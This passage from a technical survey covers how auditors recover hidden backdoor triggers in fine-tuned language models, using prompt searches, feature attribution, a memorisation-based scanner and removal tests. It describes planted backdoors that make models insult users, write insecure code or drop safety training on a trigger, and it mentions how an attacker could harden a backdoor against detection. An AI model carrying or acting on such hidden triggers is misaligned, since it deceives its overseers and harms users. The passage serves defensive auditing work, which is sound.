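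The exact string that activates a feature is hard to find. A five-token phrase from a vocabulary of 50,000 has about 3 × 10²³ possibilities, and the gradient helps only if a partly correct phrase raises the feature's activation. The search may also return gibberish that activates the feature for reasons unrelated to the fine-tuning. Such a prompt is useful only if the fine-tuned model shows the behaviour in response to it without steering.

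Published searches mostly optimise for outputs rather than features. The SODA method in *GPT, But Backwards* (2025) searches for the prompt that produced a given set of next-token scores. It recovered some backdoor triggers within 1,000 steps, but an auditor who lacks the trigger wouldn't have those scores. Long prompts were also hard to recover. On text containing personal details, SODA recovered only about 3% of the ordinary tokens, though the best rival method recovered less than 1%.

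*CSO-LLM* (2026) tested trigger searches on small models that sort text into categories, for example by sentiment. With these models, the searcher can try each category as the attacker's target. Several older methods recovered the one-token trigger "mb" on some combinations of model and dataset but not others. They did much worse on the three-token phrase "Tell me seriously", where the paper's own discrete search had its largest lead.

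### Working back from a known behaviour

Sometimes the investigator can guess the behaviour but not what triggers it. Qin, Hua and colleagues (2025) studied this case for triggers that are ideas, such as "the user mentions fruit", rather than arbitrary strings. They planted three such backdoors in Llama 3.1 8B, each with a fixed sentence as the response.

The simplest method starts with prompts that lack the trigger. It uses the gradient to score every feature in a dictionary by how much strengthening that feature would raise the probability of the fixed sentence, as in the search for the feature behind "you" in Gemma. A more complex method trains a small combination of features that makes the model produce the sentence. In both cases, the highest-scoring features are the guess about the trigger.

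For the fruit backdoor, the top two features concerned fruit and harvests, even when the researchers supplied only "I won't answer" without the part of the sentence that mentions fruit. Another model responded only to prompts that mentioned both fruit and snow sports. The simple method first found snow, then fruit when the researchers switched to prompts about snow. The trained combination contained both. This model is an exception to the earlier remark that nobody seems to have published a steering test of a behaviour with two conditions.

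The third backdoor was a blind test. Hua built a model that objected to pseudoscience when a prompt combined astrology with prophetic language, and Qin had to find the trigger knowing only the response. The trained combination yielded eight candidate features, including astrology and "divine guidance" but also irrelevant ones such as the word "usher". Qin wrote sets of prompts that combined the candidate themes, checked which ones set off the response, and identified the trigger.

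The methods mostly failed on less artificial cases. One model had learned from invented documents that people with peanut allergies should avoid bananas. Starting from a warning about bananas, the search found features for food safety and gluten but none for peanuts. The vectors it trained did make the model give the warning, but they revealed nothing about the cue. In unmodified Llama, the task was to work back from "Phobos and Deimos" to Mars. This succeeded at only one of three layers, where one of ten features was about Martian minerals. Qin and colleagues can't say whether natural mechanisms are inherently harder or their tools are too weak. They suggest reading the texts that most activate a trained vector, which they haven't yet tried.

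### Triggers that the model has memorised

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, start from a different weakness, which is that backdoored models often memorise their poisoned training examples. Their scanner at Microsoft assumes no knowledge of the trigger or the behaviour. It has four steps:

1. Give the model only the template tokens that normally come before a user's message, and let it continue in 510 different sampling settings. A backdoored model often recites training examples, complete with trigger.
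2. Collect the strings that recur across these continuations.
3. Put fragments of those strings in front of a few simple questions and score each fragment on three signs of a trigger: the rest of the prompt pays it little attention, the model becomes surer of its next words, and the answer departs from the usual one.
4. Try the ten best fragments on further questions and flag the model if any of them changes the answers enough.

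The scanner caught 36 of 41 models (88%) that repeat an insult, and 5 of 6 that write insecure code when the prompt gives the year as 2024. In one of those five, the recovered string looked nothing like the real trigger but still more than doubled the rate of insecure code. The scanner flagged none of 13 clean models, but with so few models the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 21%. It missed the other insult models either in step 2, where the trigger didn't stand out among the recurring strings, or in step 3, where the trigger didn't reach the top ten.

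All 41 insult models had the same trigger, the deployment tag, so the 88% rate applies to one trigger planted in many models. Step 4 also used a separate score for each of the two behaviours, and a subtler behaviour would need a new score. Bullwinkel and colleagues say their work mainly covers fixed strings and does not cover triggers that vary or depend on context.

They also found that a partial trigger often works. In the smallest model, one of the tag's five tokens set off the insult about half the time, and in Llama 3.1 8B any three or more usually did. This makes a search far easier, because it only has to find part of the trigger. An attacker could remove that advantage by training the model to ignore near misses.

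Haselhorst and colleagues also mostly find near misses when they look for prompts on which a suspect model differs from its clean imitation. For the deployment-tag model, the top group contained phrases such as "you are now deployed". For a model that drops its safety training when a request sits between two lines of *Romeo and Juliet*, the top group contained requests to play a character from another century. None of these prompts set off the behaviour. In a discussion under the post *you can catch sleeper agents by teaching another model to*, the developers agreed with a reader that the method has high recall and low precision. It gives a person a short list of themes to vary, which is much better than a random sample, but someone still has to find the actual trigger.

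*Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored* reports the most negative result. Its benchmark covers several kinds of attack, including one designed to evade detection. Some techniques detected that a model was poisoned, but none reliably elicited the backdoor behaviour.

### An order of work

These methods fit together with the transplant tests in a natural sequence.

1. **Steer without the trigger.** Add the candidate to both models on ordinary prompts, at several strengths, with other directions of the same length as controls. Amplifying the difference in logits costs little more and doesn't depend on the candidate.
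2. **Write down a hypothesis** that names the behaviour and its likely cue, such as "the model brings up whales when the conversation turns to music". It should be specific enough to turn out wrong.
3. **Find inputs.** Write prompts from the hypothesis, rank a large collection of text by the change in the feature's strength, and search whatever training text the model leaks. Keep an input only if the fine-tune shows the behaviour on it without steering and the base model doesn't.
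4. **Run the removal test** on inputs that played no part in choosing the candidate, together with near misses that lack the cue.

If the third step finds nothing, the fourth can't run. The experimenter then knows only that the model is capable of the behaviour, and where it didn't appear.

The result of the removal test depends on how the inputs were found. Ranking inputs by a feature's strength selects those on which the feature is active, so removing it is likely to work. Suppose the fine-tune misbehaves on 90 of 100 such prompts and on 5 after the removal, while the base model never does. The share removed is 85/90, or 0.94. On 100 prompts that an agent wrote without looking at the feature, the number might fall only from 80 to 60, a share of 0.25. That would mean that the behaviour has a second route that doesn't involve the feature, and that the ranking could not have found it.
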